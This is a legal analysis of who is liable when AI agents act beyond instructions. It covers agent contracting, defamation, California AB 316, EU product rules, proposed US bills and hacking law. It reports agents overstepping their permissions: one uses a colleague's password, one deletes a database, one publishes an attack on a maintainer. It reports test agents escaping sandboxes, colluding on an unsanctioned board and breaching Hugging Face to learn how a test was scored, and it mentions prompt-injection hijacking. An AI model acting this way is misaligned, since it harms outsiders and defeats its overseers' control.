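Nobody is known to have taken the Davos dispute to court. If the organizers had sued Heyneman for the 24,000 francs, the fact that he was asleep would not have been a sufficient defense under either section 14 of UETA or article 5 of the model law. But neither provision makes a deal binding by itself, so the organizers would still have had to show that the agent's agreement counted as his.

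Lawyers would probably start with agency law, but a legal agent has to consent to act for the principal, as Frankfurt Kurnit explains. Software cannot consent, so a court would have to apply the rules by analogy.

Actual authority is permission that the principal has given the agent, expressly or by implication. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the original *New York Times* story, reports that Heyneman's agent went against his instructions. On those facts, he gave no express permission. A request to arrange a talk also does not normally imply permission to spend $31,000, and Yao reaches the same conclusion. But if Heyneman had regularly let the agent conclude paid deals without objecting, a court might find implied authority. Otherwise, he would owe nothing on the basis of actual authority alone.

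The organizers would have a stronger argument from apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission because of something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurance that it could agree to a price would not be enough, but Heyneman had let the software contact strangers on his behalf. If the messages appeared to come from Heyneman himself, the Swiss businessman would have had no reason to think about authority, and a court would probably hold Heyneman to them. The organizers could then claim their loss, which might be less than the full price if they could sell the sponsorship to someone else.

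It is not publicly known whether the businessman realized he was dealing with an AI. If he did, the organizers' case would be weaker but not hopeless. Businesses buy from one another through software every day, and a seller does not have to confirm each order with the buyer. But this was a personal assistant program that went from asking for a coffee meeting to promising a five-figure sum, and the businessman could have checked with one message to Heyneman. Relying on a program's commitment becomes less reasonable as the commitment gets larger and more unusual.

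Heyneman could also plead mistake. The hardest problem in *Quoine* would not arise, because the other party was human and a court could ask directly what that person knew. But the majority's reasoning would count against Heyneman, because he wrongly assumed that his agent would behave, much as the customers in *Quoine* assumed that the exchange would not fail. Mance's test might not help him either. The price in *Quoine* was 250 times the market rate, which is obviously an error, whereas 24,000 francs may be an ordinary price for a sponsorship in Davos. Article 8 of the model law would lead to the same question, and Heyneman would escape the contract only if the businessman should have seen that Heyneman did not expect the deal.

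Swiss law, which might well govern a contract with Swiss organizers, takes a middle course. A party can withdraw because of a fundamental error, but a careless party must compensate the other side for the loss caused by the contract's failure, unless the other side knew or should have known of the error. Heyneman might then have owed the cost of a night's wasted arrangements, which could have been very little.

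A principal can ratify an unauthorized act by knowingly taking its benefits. Heyneman would have ratified the sponsorship deal if he had taken the sponsor's place on the program, but he refused to pay for it. His later payment to attend does not show that he accepted the sponsorship.

### Holding the user to means he did not choose

The usual reason for binding the user is that he chose the tool and takes its benefits. This is persuasive for a ticket machine, because the owner sets the price and the machine charges it. An AI agent, however, chooses its own means. Heyneman picked the goal, but he did not pick the businessman, the negotiating position or the sponsorship, and he wanted no benefit from the deal, which he refused as soon as he saw it. Yao compares a user in Heyneman's position to someone who hires an independent contractor. Responsibility for an unauthorized commitment might then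 fall on the company that let the agent make it without a spending limit or a request for confirmation.

The best reply compares the user with the person on the other side of the deal. The organizers did not choose the agent and could not see its instructions or limit what it did. Heyneman could have done all of these things, or used a different product. Under agency law, an outsider can also usually sue a human assistant who claimed a power he lacked, but nobody can sue the software. If the user is not bound either, people who deal with AI agents are worse off than people who deal with human ones.

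Users who had a right to disown their agents' deals could also abuse it by keeping the ones that turned out well and canceling the rest. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier likewise argues that companies should not be able to honor their agents' statements only when it suits them. He adds that businesses would have a strong incentive to replace staff with AI if that removed their liability for mistakes.

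These arguments are convincing when a company puts an agent in front of its customers, or when the other side has relied on the deal. They are much weaker when the user is a private individual who objects the next morning, before anyone has spent anything. Making him pay the full price would protect a bargain that no human on his side wanted. A court or legislature could borrow the conditions that UETA sets for the man who orders too many chairs. The user would have to object promptly and take no benefit, and would also have to pay any costs the other side had reasonably incurred. Such a rule would not suit an exchange like Quoine's, where prices can move so far overnight that a day to reconsider is worth money.

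The model law does not prevent a user from trying to recover what he has to pay from the company that supplied the agent, but his contract with that company might. Frankfurt Kurnit expects suppliers to disclaim liability, limit damages and make human oversight a condition of use. A user who had agreed to check the agent's work but left it unsupervised would have difficulty recovering his losses from the supplier.

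## Harm done by an AI agent that went beyond its instructions

The Davos organizers chose to deal with Heyneman's agent, but in February 2026 an AI agent harmed someone who had made no such choice. A software maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, rejected the agent's code, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Yao, relying on the maintainer's account, reports that the agent's operator had let it find bugs, propose changes, answer comments and write a blog. The operator had not asked for an attack and did not read the post before it appeared.

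An operator whose AI agent went beyond its instructions may argue that he is responsible only for what he told it to do. If he is right, the victim must find a claim against whoever built the agent, or bear the loss.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316 bars the simplest form of that argument. The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to none (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Baker Botts). An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the state's labor federation among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

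Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code now bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore applies to the company that trained the model, the firm that customized it and the person who typed the request. The definition of AI is broad enough to cover both a driverless taxi and an agent that sends email.

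A defendant keeps every other affirmative defense (one the defendant must raise and prove) and may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a defendant may also offer evidence of comparative fault to argue that someone else was more to blame. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remained, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

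Suppose a property manager in Fresno tells an agent to chase a tenant for late rent. The agent phones the tenant's employer, who fires her, and she has a good claim against someone. The manager cannot argue to the jury that the software acted by itself, but he can show that nobody had ever known the product to contact anyone but the debtor, and that the developer had changed it the night before without warning him. The jury will therefore hear much of the evidence about the agent's independence. It may use that evidence to decide whether the manager was careful or whether the developer was more careless, but not to blame the agent. Judges will have to keep the permitted uses separate from the forbidden one, though a skilled defense lawyer will blur them.

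AB 316 gives the tenant no new claim. She must still prove carelessness, a defect or some other recognized wrong, and she may recover nothing if everyone took reasonable care.

The statute also does not tell the jury how to divide the fault between the manager and the developer. The manager can blame the developer's design, and the developer can blame the manager's vague instruction. Suppose the tenant has lost $60,000 in wages and suffered distress worth $40,000, and the jury puts 25 percent of the fault on the manager and 75 percent on the developer. In California, each careless defendant owes all of the financial loss but only its own share of the distress. If the developer is bankrupt, the manager owes $70,000, which is all of the lost wages plus a quarter of the damages for distress.

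### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao proposes a method that draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom people act together when each intends the joint activity, plans to achieve it partly through the other's contribution, adjusts to what the other does, keeps going as long as the other does, and knows that all of this is mutual. Yao thinks AI agents can only imitate this, by adjusting to feedback and splitting a goal into steps, and that users may relax as they would with a competent colleague. Harm tends to occur where the imitation fails, and Yao matches each type of failure to a rule that courts already apply to people.

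| Interaction | Example | Rule borrowed | Who mainly answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A user runs a search and decides what to do with the results | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaborative planning: the human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Heyneman's agent | Right to control a worker | The developer or deployer for high-risk means, unless the user chose or knowingly approved them |
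| Collaborative planning: the AI advises and the human acts | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional reliance on a consultant | The professional, unless the product hid how uncertain its answer was |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot begins, unprompted, to encourage self-harm | Frolic and detour | The developer, without proof of fault |

Yao uses the control test, which covers agents that choose their own means, to compare Heyneman with someone who hires an independent contractor.

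Under professional reliance, a doctor who follows a radiologist's reading must still question advice that is obviously wrong, and she shares the blame if she doesn't. But she can't question a flaw she can't see, so if the radiologist presents a guess as an established fact, the blame moves back to the radiologist as negligent misrepresentation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case about invented citations, Yao would ask whether the screen distinguished generated text from retrieved cases and displayed a warning to check. The court sanctioned the lawyers, who had continued to defend the citations after others questioned them.

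Frolic and detour are old names for ways an employee can stray from the job. A courier who stops for coffee a street from his route is on a detour, and his employer is still liable if he hits someone. If he crosses town to see a friend, he is on a frolic, and the employer may not be liable. Yao treats an agent that abandons its user's goal as being on a "computational frolic". In Yao's view, any liability the user had for the agent's conduct then ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for selling a product that could depart from the user's plan without checking with the user.

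### Four questions about one step

To decide which rule applies, Yao would have courts classify the harmful step and not the whole incident. They would put four questions to the interaction log:

1. Had a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, in the ordinary way that means connect to ends?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
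4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step does so if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, has legal consequences or reaches beyond the user's usual systems.

A step counts as drift only if the chain linking it to the user's goal is broken, or if it pursues a new final aim that nobody had put to the user. An unauthorized step that still serves the user's goal is collaborative planning. The fourth question is used to determine whether the product should have asked for confirmation, and its answer does not affect how the step is classified.

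Dana's agent found a colleague's password and used it to cancel the old caterer. Canceling one caterer is a natural part of hiring another, so a chain connects the cancellation to the goal Dana set, a lunch for 60 people. But the agent had no permission to use the password, and the cancellation cost money and affected an outsider. Under Yao's rule, this is a bad choice of means, which the control test governs, and the agent's developer and Dana's employer would have to explain the missing safeguard. If the agent had used the password to buy cryptocurrency, no chain would connect the purchase to the lunch, and the purchase would be drift.

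Yao also wants developers to meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard. An agent would describe any high-risk act and get consent before doing it, show how sure it was of its advice, check periodically that it was still serving the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody could alter. A user who knowingly switched on an autonomous mode might bear more of the fault, but "send replies automatically" would not count as consent to send false accusations to a stranger's employer.

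### The attack on the maintainer

Yao divides the February case into three moments. First, the operator gave the agent a lawful goal and let it choose the means, which Yao classes as collaborative planning. The interaction moved toward drift when the agent responded to a rejected contribution by attacking a person. When the agent published the post without human review, the question again became one of design. The operator's share of the fault would depend on how much freedom he had knowingly given the agent and whether he had ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer might bear the primary liability if the system allowed publication without specific permissions or a review step.

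Yao's four questions give a less clear result at the second moment. The operator had set a goal, and blogging was among the things the agent could do. Publishing an attack on a named person plainly affects an outsider, so the agent should have asked first. The remaining question is whether the post can be traced back to the goal. It could have been a crude way of getting the code accepted by criticizing the person who turned it down, or injuring his reputation could have been a new aim, unrelated to fixing bugs. The log might contain a subgoal that appears to settle this, but it would be weak evidence, because a language model can generate a plausible subgoal for almost any action.

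It is uncertain whether the chain of causation holds when an agent goes beyond its instructions. If it does, the control test applies and the operator's choices count. Otherwise, the operator is no longer liable for the agent's conduct.

The maintainer would have a stronger claim under ordinary defamation law. The claim would require a false statement of fact, since harsh opinion is not enough, and in the United States a private person must also show at least carelessness. An operator looks careless if he lets software publish about real people under an account he controls and never reads what it publishes, whether or not the agent strayed from its goal. Approving each post before publication would have taken him a minute. He could hardly defend himself by saying that he hadn't asked for that particular post, just as a newspaper owner could hardly do so after printing a letter unread.

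It is harder to argue that a developer should pay. The agent ran in a setup like OpenClaw, software that people install themselves and connect to a language model of their choice, so the operator was both the deployer and the user. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty for a business that builds an agent on an open model and runs it in another company's cloud. The model's maker, the cloud provider and the business all contributed, and a victim may not be able to tell which of them could have prevented the harm.

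### Can a machine go on a frolic?

An employer escapes liability when an employee is on a "frolic", such as driving across town to see a friend, because the trip has nothing to do with the employer's business. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law puts an employee's act outside the job when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An AI agent has no personal purposes of this kind, and when it overreaches it is usually still working toward the user's goal by bad means, as PocketOS's agent was when it deleted the database to get past a credential problem. If courts followed the employment cases closely, they would hardly ever find an agent on a frolic.

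The clearest exception is an agent that someone else has hijacked. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may carry them out. If Dana's agent read such a page and emailed the guest list to a stranger, it would be serving another person's purpose rather than hers. The user has a good argument that the act was the attacker's. The developer's legal position depends on how well it guarded against this known type of attack.

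The doctrine also works differently when an AI agent takes the employee's place, because nobody can sue the agent. If the courier hits a pedestrian on the way to his friend's house, the pedestrian can still sue the courier. If an AI agent causes the harm and the user isn't liable, the victim has nobody to sue unless the law makes someone else liable. Yao would make the developer liable. That may be the right choice, but it doesn't follow from the employment cases, in which courts have never moved liability from the employer to the school that trained the driver. The argument for it has to come from product law.

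Yao could fairly answer that the borrowed rule is only an analogy for deciding when the user's plan has ended, and that its results matter more than its origin. Those results are attractive for the companion chatbot, where the user is usually the victim, but less so when the user is a business and the victim is a stranger.

Yao writes that the user's "vicarious liability" detaches. The quotation marks are apt, because on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's reasoning a user has no vicarious liability for software in the first place. The user remains responsible for their own carelessness, such as choosing an unsuitable agent, leaving a powerful password within its reach or ignoring an earlier warning, even if the agent later goes beyond its instructions. Yao accepts this in the maintainer's case, where the operator's share of responsibility depends on how much freedom he gave the agent and which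 warning signs he ignored. Read this way, the framework doesn't free careless users from liability, but it would if a court treated the word "completely", which Yao uses for the chatbot's user, as a general rule.

The control test creates a worse incentive because it favors the user who supervises least. Dana, who edits her agent's emails, would count as controlling how the work is done, while a colleague who clicked "don't ask again" on the first morning would look like an uninvolved client. Yao responds that knowingly granting broad authority can itself be negligent. Contractor law has similar exceptions, under which a hirer can be liable for choosing an incompetent contractor or for handing over especially dangerous work. Courts would need to apply those exceptions generously to avoid encouraging users to supervise less.

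Yao presents the framework as a proposal that nobody has yet tested against decided cases, and warns that users may get used to confirmation prompts and stop reading them. Experience with coding agents suggests that this happens.

### When the log is missing

The method depends on the log, which is usually held by a company that may have to pay damages. Yao would therefore treat a missing, selective or altered log as evidence that the product was badly designed. A court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the party that controlled them (an *adverse inference*), or make that party disprove the claim.

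Yao goes further than American courts usually do. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data was unfavorable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that never recorded its agent's tool calls has lost no data, so the rule would not apply. Yao's claim that poor logging is itself a design defect would cover such a company and remove the advantage it would otherwise gain by recording as little as possible.

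The inference should fall on whoever decided what to record, which is the firm if it sells the agent as an online service. It would be harsh to apply it to a private person who ran an agent on a laptop and deleted old files to free space. A company may also hold only part of the records. In the PocketOS case, the coding tool's maker had the record of the approvals and the hosting company had the record of the deletion command. Full logs of an assistant's work also create a privacy risk, because they contain its user's private correspondence and often other people's.

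If a company claims that the user approved a step, and its product would ordinarily have recorded the approval, a court should probably assume there was no approval unless the company produces the record. The missing record would not prove that the product was defective in any other way, just as the loss of a car's data recorder in a fire does not prove that Autopilot was on.

### Making the deployer pay

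Legislatures could make a business liable for its AI agents as it is for its employees, or make developers strictly liable for what their agents do. Either scheme would be simpler and would spare the victim from having to argue about logs.

The strongest argument for employer-style liability is the case of a delivery company that replaces its dispatchers with an agent. When a human dispatcher carelessly sent a van down a closed road, the company paid for the harm. If the agent makes the same mistake and every human involved was careful, the company may owe nothing, even though it now saves the dispatcher's wages. Employer-style liability would make the company pay in both cases. The company chose the agent, profits from it, decides what it can access and can buy insurance, and the victim can identify the company.

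Vicarious liability is hard to apply because it requires a wrong by someone else, and an AI agent cannot legally commit one. Baker McKenzie thinks the employment rules still point toward holding the company liable, and would examine the permissions, credentials and instructions it gave the agent. A court may accept this reasoning, but a statute would be safer. It could make a business liable whenever a careful employee would not have done what the agent did, which is close to Widen and Koopman's proposal for the "Computer Driver". That test would leave unclear how to treat acts no employee could perform, such as sending a thousand wrong notices in a second.

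The main objection is that the rule is unfair to deployers, who often cannot inspect the model or prevent its errors. A dental practice with six staff can decide whether its booking agent may send email, but it cannot find out why the agent sent the wrong patient's records. The practice could try to recover its loss from the supplier, but the supplier wrote the contract and may have excluded its own liability. The rule therefore makes most sense if the deployer pays the victim first and the law stops suppliers from using contracts to avoid their share of the liability.

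### Making the developer pay

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". Deployers, cloud providers and users would be exempt, and contracts requiring others to cover the developer's liability would be void. A developer that released its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model, would stay strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by later versions.

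Under this bill the three tests would hardly matter to compensation, because nobody would need to know whether a human was supervising the agent or could have stopped it. That is the bill's strength, since a victim cannot prove what happened inside a system she has never seen. The bill also encourages care that courts are bad at judging. A company that pays for every disaster has reason to test more or hold back a release, even where no jury could identify a missing precaution. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued for strict liability for frontier developers in 2024, in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*.

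The main objection is that the developer did not choose the task or issue the passwords. If a firm connects a general-purpose model to the controls of a chemical plant and switches off every approval prompt, it seems more sensible to hold the firm liable. Exempting the firm also removes a reason for it to be careful. The institute's bill preserves negligence claims under existing law, but this is hard to reconcile with its exemption for deployers. Limiting the bill to catastrophes weakens the objection but leaves most injuries, including the tenant's and the maintainer's, under existing law.

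The institute's second model bill takes a middle position. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party had altered it substantially and unforeseeably. A victim could recover full damages from any responsible developer, distributor or deployer, and those responsible would divide the amount according to their contribution to the harm. In judging whether a model was defective, courts would consider its testing, its security and its mechanisms for human control. Authority to control the agent would therefore still matter, but as a question of design, because an agent with no working stop button would be easier to call defective.

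Courts are already moving toward treating AI as a product without new statutes. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide go ahead and accepted that the chatbot app could be a product. The ruling was preliminary, and it concerned a chatbot's conversations rather than an agent's actions.

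The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorized modifications, but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This treatment of deployers is sensible, since a victim would not lose her claim just because the developer was bankrupt or out of reach.

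For most injuries to strangers, it is better to let the victim claim against the business that deployed the agent, and let that business recover from the developer whatever part of the loss the design caused. The business is easier to find than the developer, and it will have the contract and usually some of the logs. Private users should owe compensation only for their own carelessness, because they rarely have insurance for this or any way to judge the product.

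### What American officials want

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports his view that the humans who operate the agents are accountable. He wants to rely on the FTC's existing powers. Brinsa adds that he suggested extending to AI developers the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, interprets Ferguson's position to mean that a company's duties to consumers cover what its agents do.

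Ferguson took a narrower view of developers' responsibility in 2024. He dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate consumer reviews, because he thought the provider of a tool with lawful uses was at fault only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. The two positions are compatible when a person tells a tool to do something wrong, but when nobody gave such an instruction, the principle that a human must be responsible does not identify which one. The blogging agent's operator gave no unlawful order, and its developer had no customer who was using it to break the law.

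His remarks are also not law, as Brinsa points out, and the FTC has instructions that favor the opposite approach. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review earlier investigations for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that by October 2026 the agency was nevertheless planning to seek testimony from executives at the leading developers.

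The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That policy can work only if the lawsuits can succeed, and Weil doubts that they can in some of the worst cases. He says an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, quotes both men. Weil's statement is too broad for injuries caused by carelessness, since negligence and product claims are available against people and companies, but it is a fair warning about harm that nobody intended or carelessly allowed.

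Two bills would change how much a developer's care matters to its liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. If a developer had tested its agent thoroughly and the agent still broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would probably lose a suit against the developer under the senators' bill but win under Trahan's.

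The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of the current proposals. Three members of the House, one of them a Republican, announced an outline on 19 November 2026 in a statement that emphasized civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the later discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill is not law, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

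This bill comes closer than any other American proposal to addressing actions by an agent that nobody ordered. It would help Dana's guests if their medical details reached the wrong people, and the car rental firms that lost their bookings, but perhaps not PocketOS, which was the agent's user, not a third party. The word "unintended" will need a careful definition. If it means unintended by the developer, the bill would cover harm that a criminal deliberately uses an agent to cause. If it means unintended by the user, developers will have a reason to argue that the user intended the harm, and the dispute will again be about what the user authorized.

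### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces the existing EU rules and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. If a government is late, an injured person cannot use the directive itself against a private company and must rely on the older national rules until parliament passes new ones.

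The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, which could protect volunteers who build an agent like the one that attacked the maintainer. A company that puts the same code into a commercial product is not exempt. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. Like California's law, the directive removes autonomy as an excuse, but it is firmer because it also identifies who is liable, though the claimant must still show a defect.

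The directive also contains something like Yao's adverse inference. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company rebuts the presumption. The claimant does not have to show that the company meant to hide anything.

If a product defect and another person's conduct, such as a user's carelessness, together injure a stranger, the manufacturer owes the stranger full compensation and may then seek a contribution from the other person. If such a rule had governed *Benavides*, the victims could have collected from Tesla the two-thirds of their loss that the jury attributed to the driver.

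The directive excludes most of the harm that agents working with email, money and files will cause. It compensates only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data that is not used professionally. PocketOS could not claim for its business database. The maintainer could claim for a medically recognized psychological injury, but not for damage to his reputation. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive to ease fault-based claims over AI, but dropped it in 2025, so victims of the excluded harms depend on other laws. Dana's guests, if they lived in the EU, could seek damages under data protection law from the organization that controlled their information. That would be her employer, which had connected the agent to the shared drive.

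## Hacking and other offences that require intent

Prosecutors in a hacking case must prove what the defendant knew or intended, whereas an injured person can win under the EU's new product rules without showing what anyone at the company knew or wanted. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. The Act also covers intruders who cause damage recklessly or by accident, but only if they meant to get in. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the intruder to have known that the access was unauthorized. The charges against Vasquez and Riad, the supervising drivers, required serious carelessness but no wish to hurt anyone.

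Suppose a recruiter asks an AI agent to find out what a rival firm pays its engineers, expecting it to read job advertisements. The agent finds a leaked password, logs in to the rival's payroll system and returns with a spreadsheet of salaries. A person who did this would be guilty of hacking. The agent cannot be guilty, because nobody can charge it and the law does not recognize it as having a state of mind. The recruiter can have the required intent, but in this case she did not intend the agent to log in to the rival's system.

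If the supervisor had told the agent to get into the payroll system, her own intent would meet the intent requirement. Courts have long convicted people who commit crimes through someone who does not understand that the act is wrong, such as a thief who sends a small child to take another person's bag. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent and treat the theft as the adult's. A program fits that role at least as well as a child.

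According to Baker McKenzie, an executive order of June 2026 directs the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with the help of AI, expressly including those who use agents to obtain data illegally. Only Congress can create a federal crime or remove the need to prove intent, so the order gives prosecutors no new legal basis for charging the recruiter who expected job advertisements, or a company whose agents hack a stranger during a test.

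### Told to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face

The second case is real. Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and breached other organizations, and that nobody was quite sure who was liable.

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The independent evaluator METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation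 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

OpenAI's staff had authorized hacking for a test of the models' hacking ability. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. What the staff could see is disputed. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so apparently nobody at OpenAI knew of the attack while it was happening.

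OpenAI could hardly have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face, but it could have predicted this kind of event, because it was testing how well the models broke into computers and had isolated their environment to prevent an escape.

Accounts differ on what the agents were after. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face described an attempt to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that the intruders had access to five customer datasets and opened them. METR thought the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers. An account quoted by City & State PA (2026) describes a search for secret information that a model "could use to cheat the evaluation". For a human intruder, the motive would affect the sentence more than the verdict, because the entry itself was deliberate in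 every account. The motive matters more to anyone who proposes to infer legal intent from the machine's behavior.

### A simulation with a real internet connection

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic gives its own account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

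The staff had authorized attacks on what they took to be simulated targets. They evidently did not know that the connection was live, though someone could have found out before the test by checking whether the machines could reach an outside address. Misconfiguring a network is an ordinary mistake, and a company that tests attack tools should expect to make it eventually. That is a good reason to call the company careless, but it is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic intended to enter a stranger's computer.

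Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A human security tester in the same position, hired to attack a mock-up but mistakenly given a real company's address, would have a strong defense to a charge of intentional unauthorized access. That defense would weaken with each sign he dismissed that the target was real. So even if a court treated the model as having a mind, the Anthropic incidents would look like recklessness. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had left the area in which they had permission to attack anything.

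### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in.

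Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in networks and attack them unaided, and that they behaved unpredictably and could be destructive or deceptive in completing a task. OpenAI had also been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, he says, yet it removed the protections it builds into its public products and ran the models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". He dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

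The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information, and that swarms of them gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports the allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

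Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs that agents had escaped. The difference would matter a great deal in a criminal case, because a person who ignores a warning has seen it and may be reckless, while a person who misses it is at most negligent. Either will support the claims Bonta has brought, so he does not have to choose.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The point about other labs is a weak defense, because the attack is harder to call a surprise if everyone in the industry has seen the problem. The improvements are a better answer to the nuisance claim,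 which asks a court to end a continuing danger, because the state will have to show that the danger remains.

Bonta wants court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, as well as civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every misleading safety assurance to every customer. Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

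### The suit that does plead hacking

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued the same defendants seven weeks earlier, and it did accuse OpenAI of breaking a hacking law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the claim relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which also supports civil claims. The section applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

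The words about causing access help LASST, because OpenAI started the agents and LASST doesn't have to claim that an employee accessed the computers. It is harder to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If it is enough to know that agents are entering outside computers in general, the earlier warning signs could prove the claim. If OpenAI had to know about Hugging Face specifically, its account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face is a strong defence.

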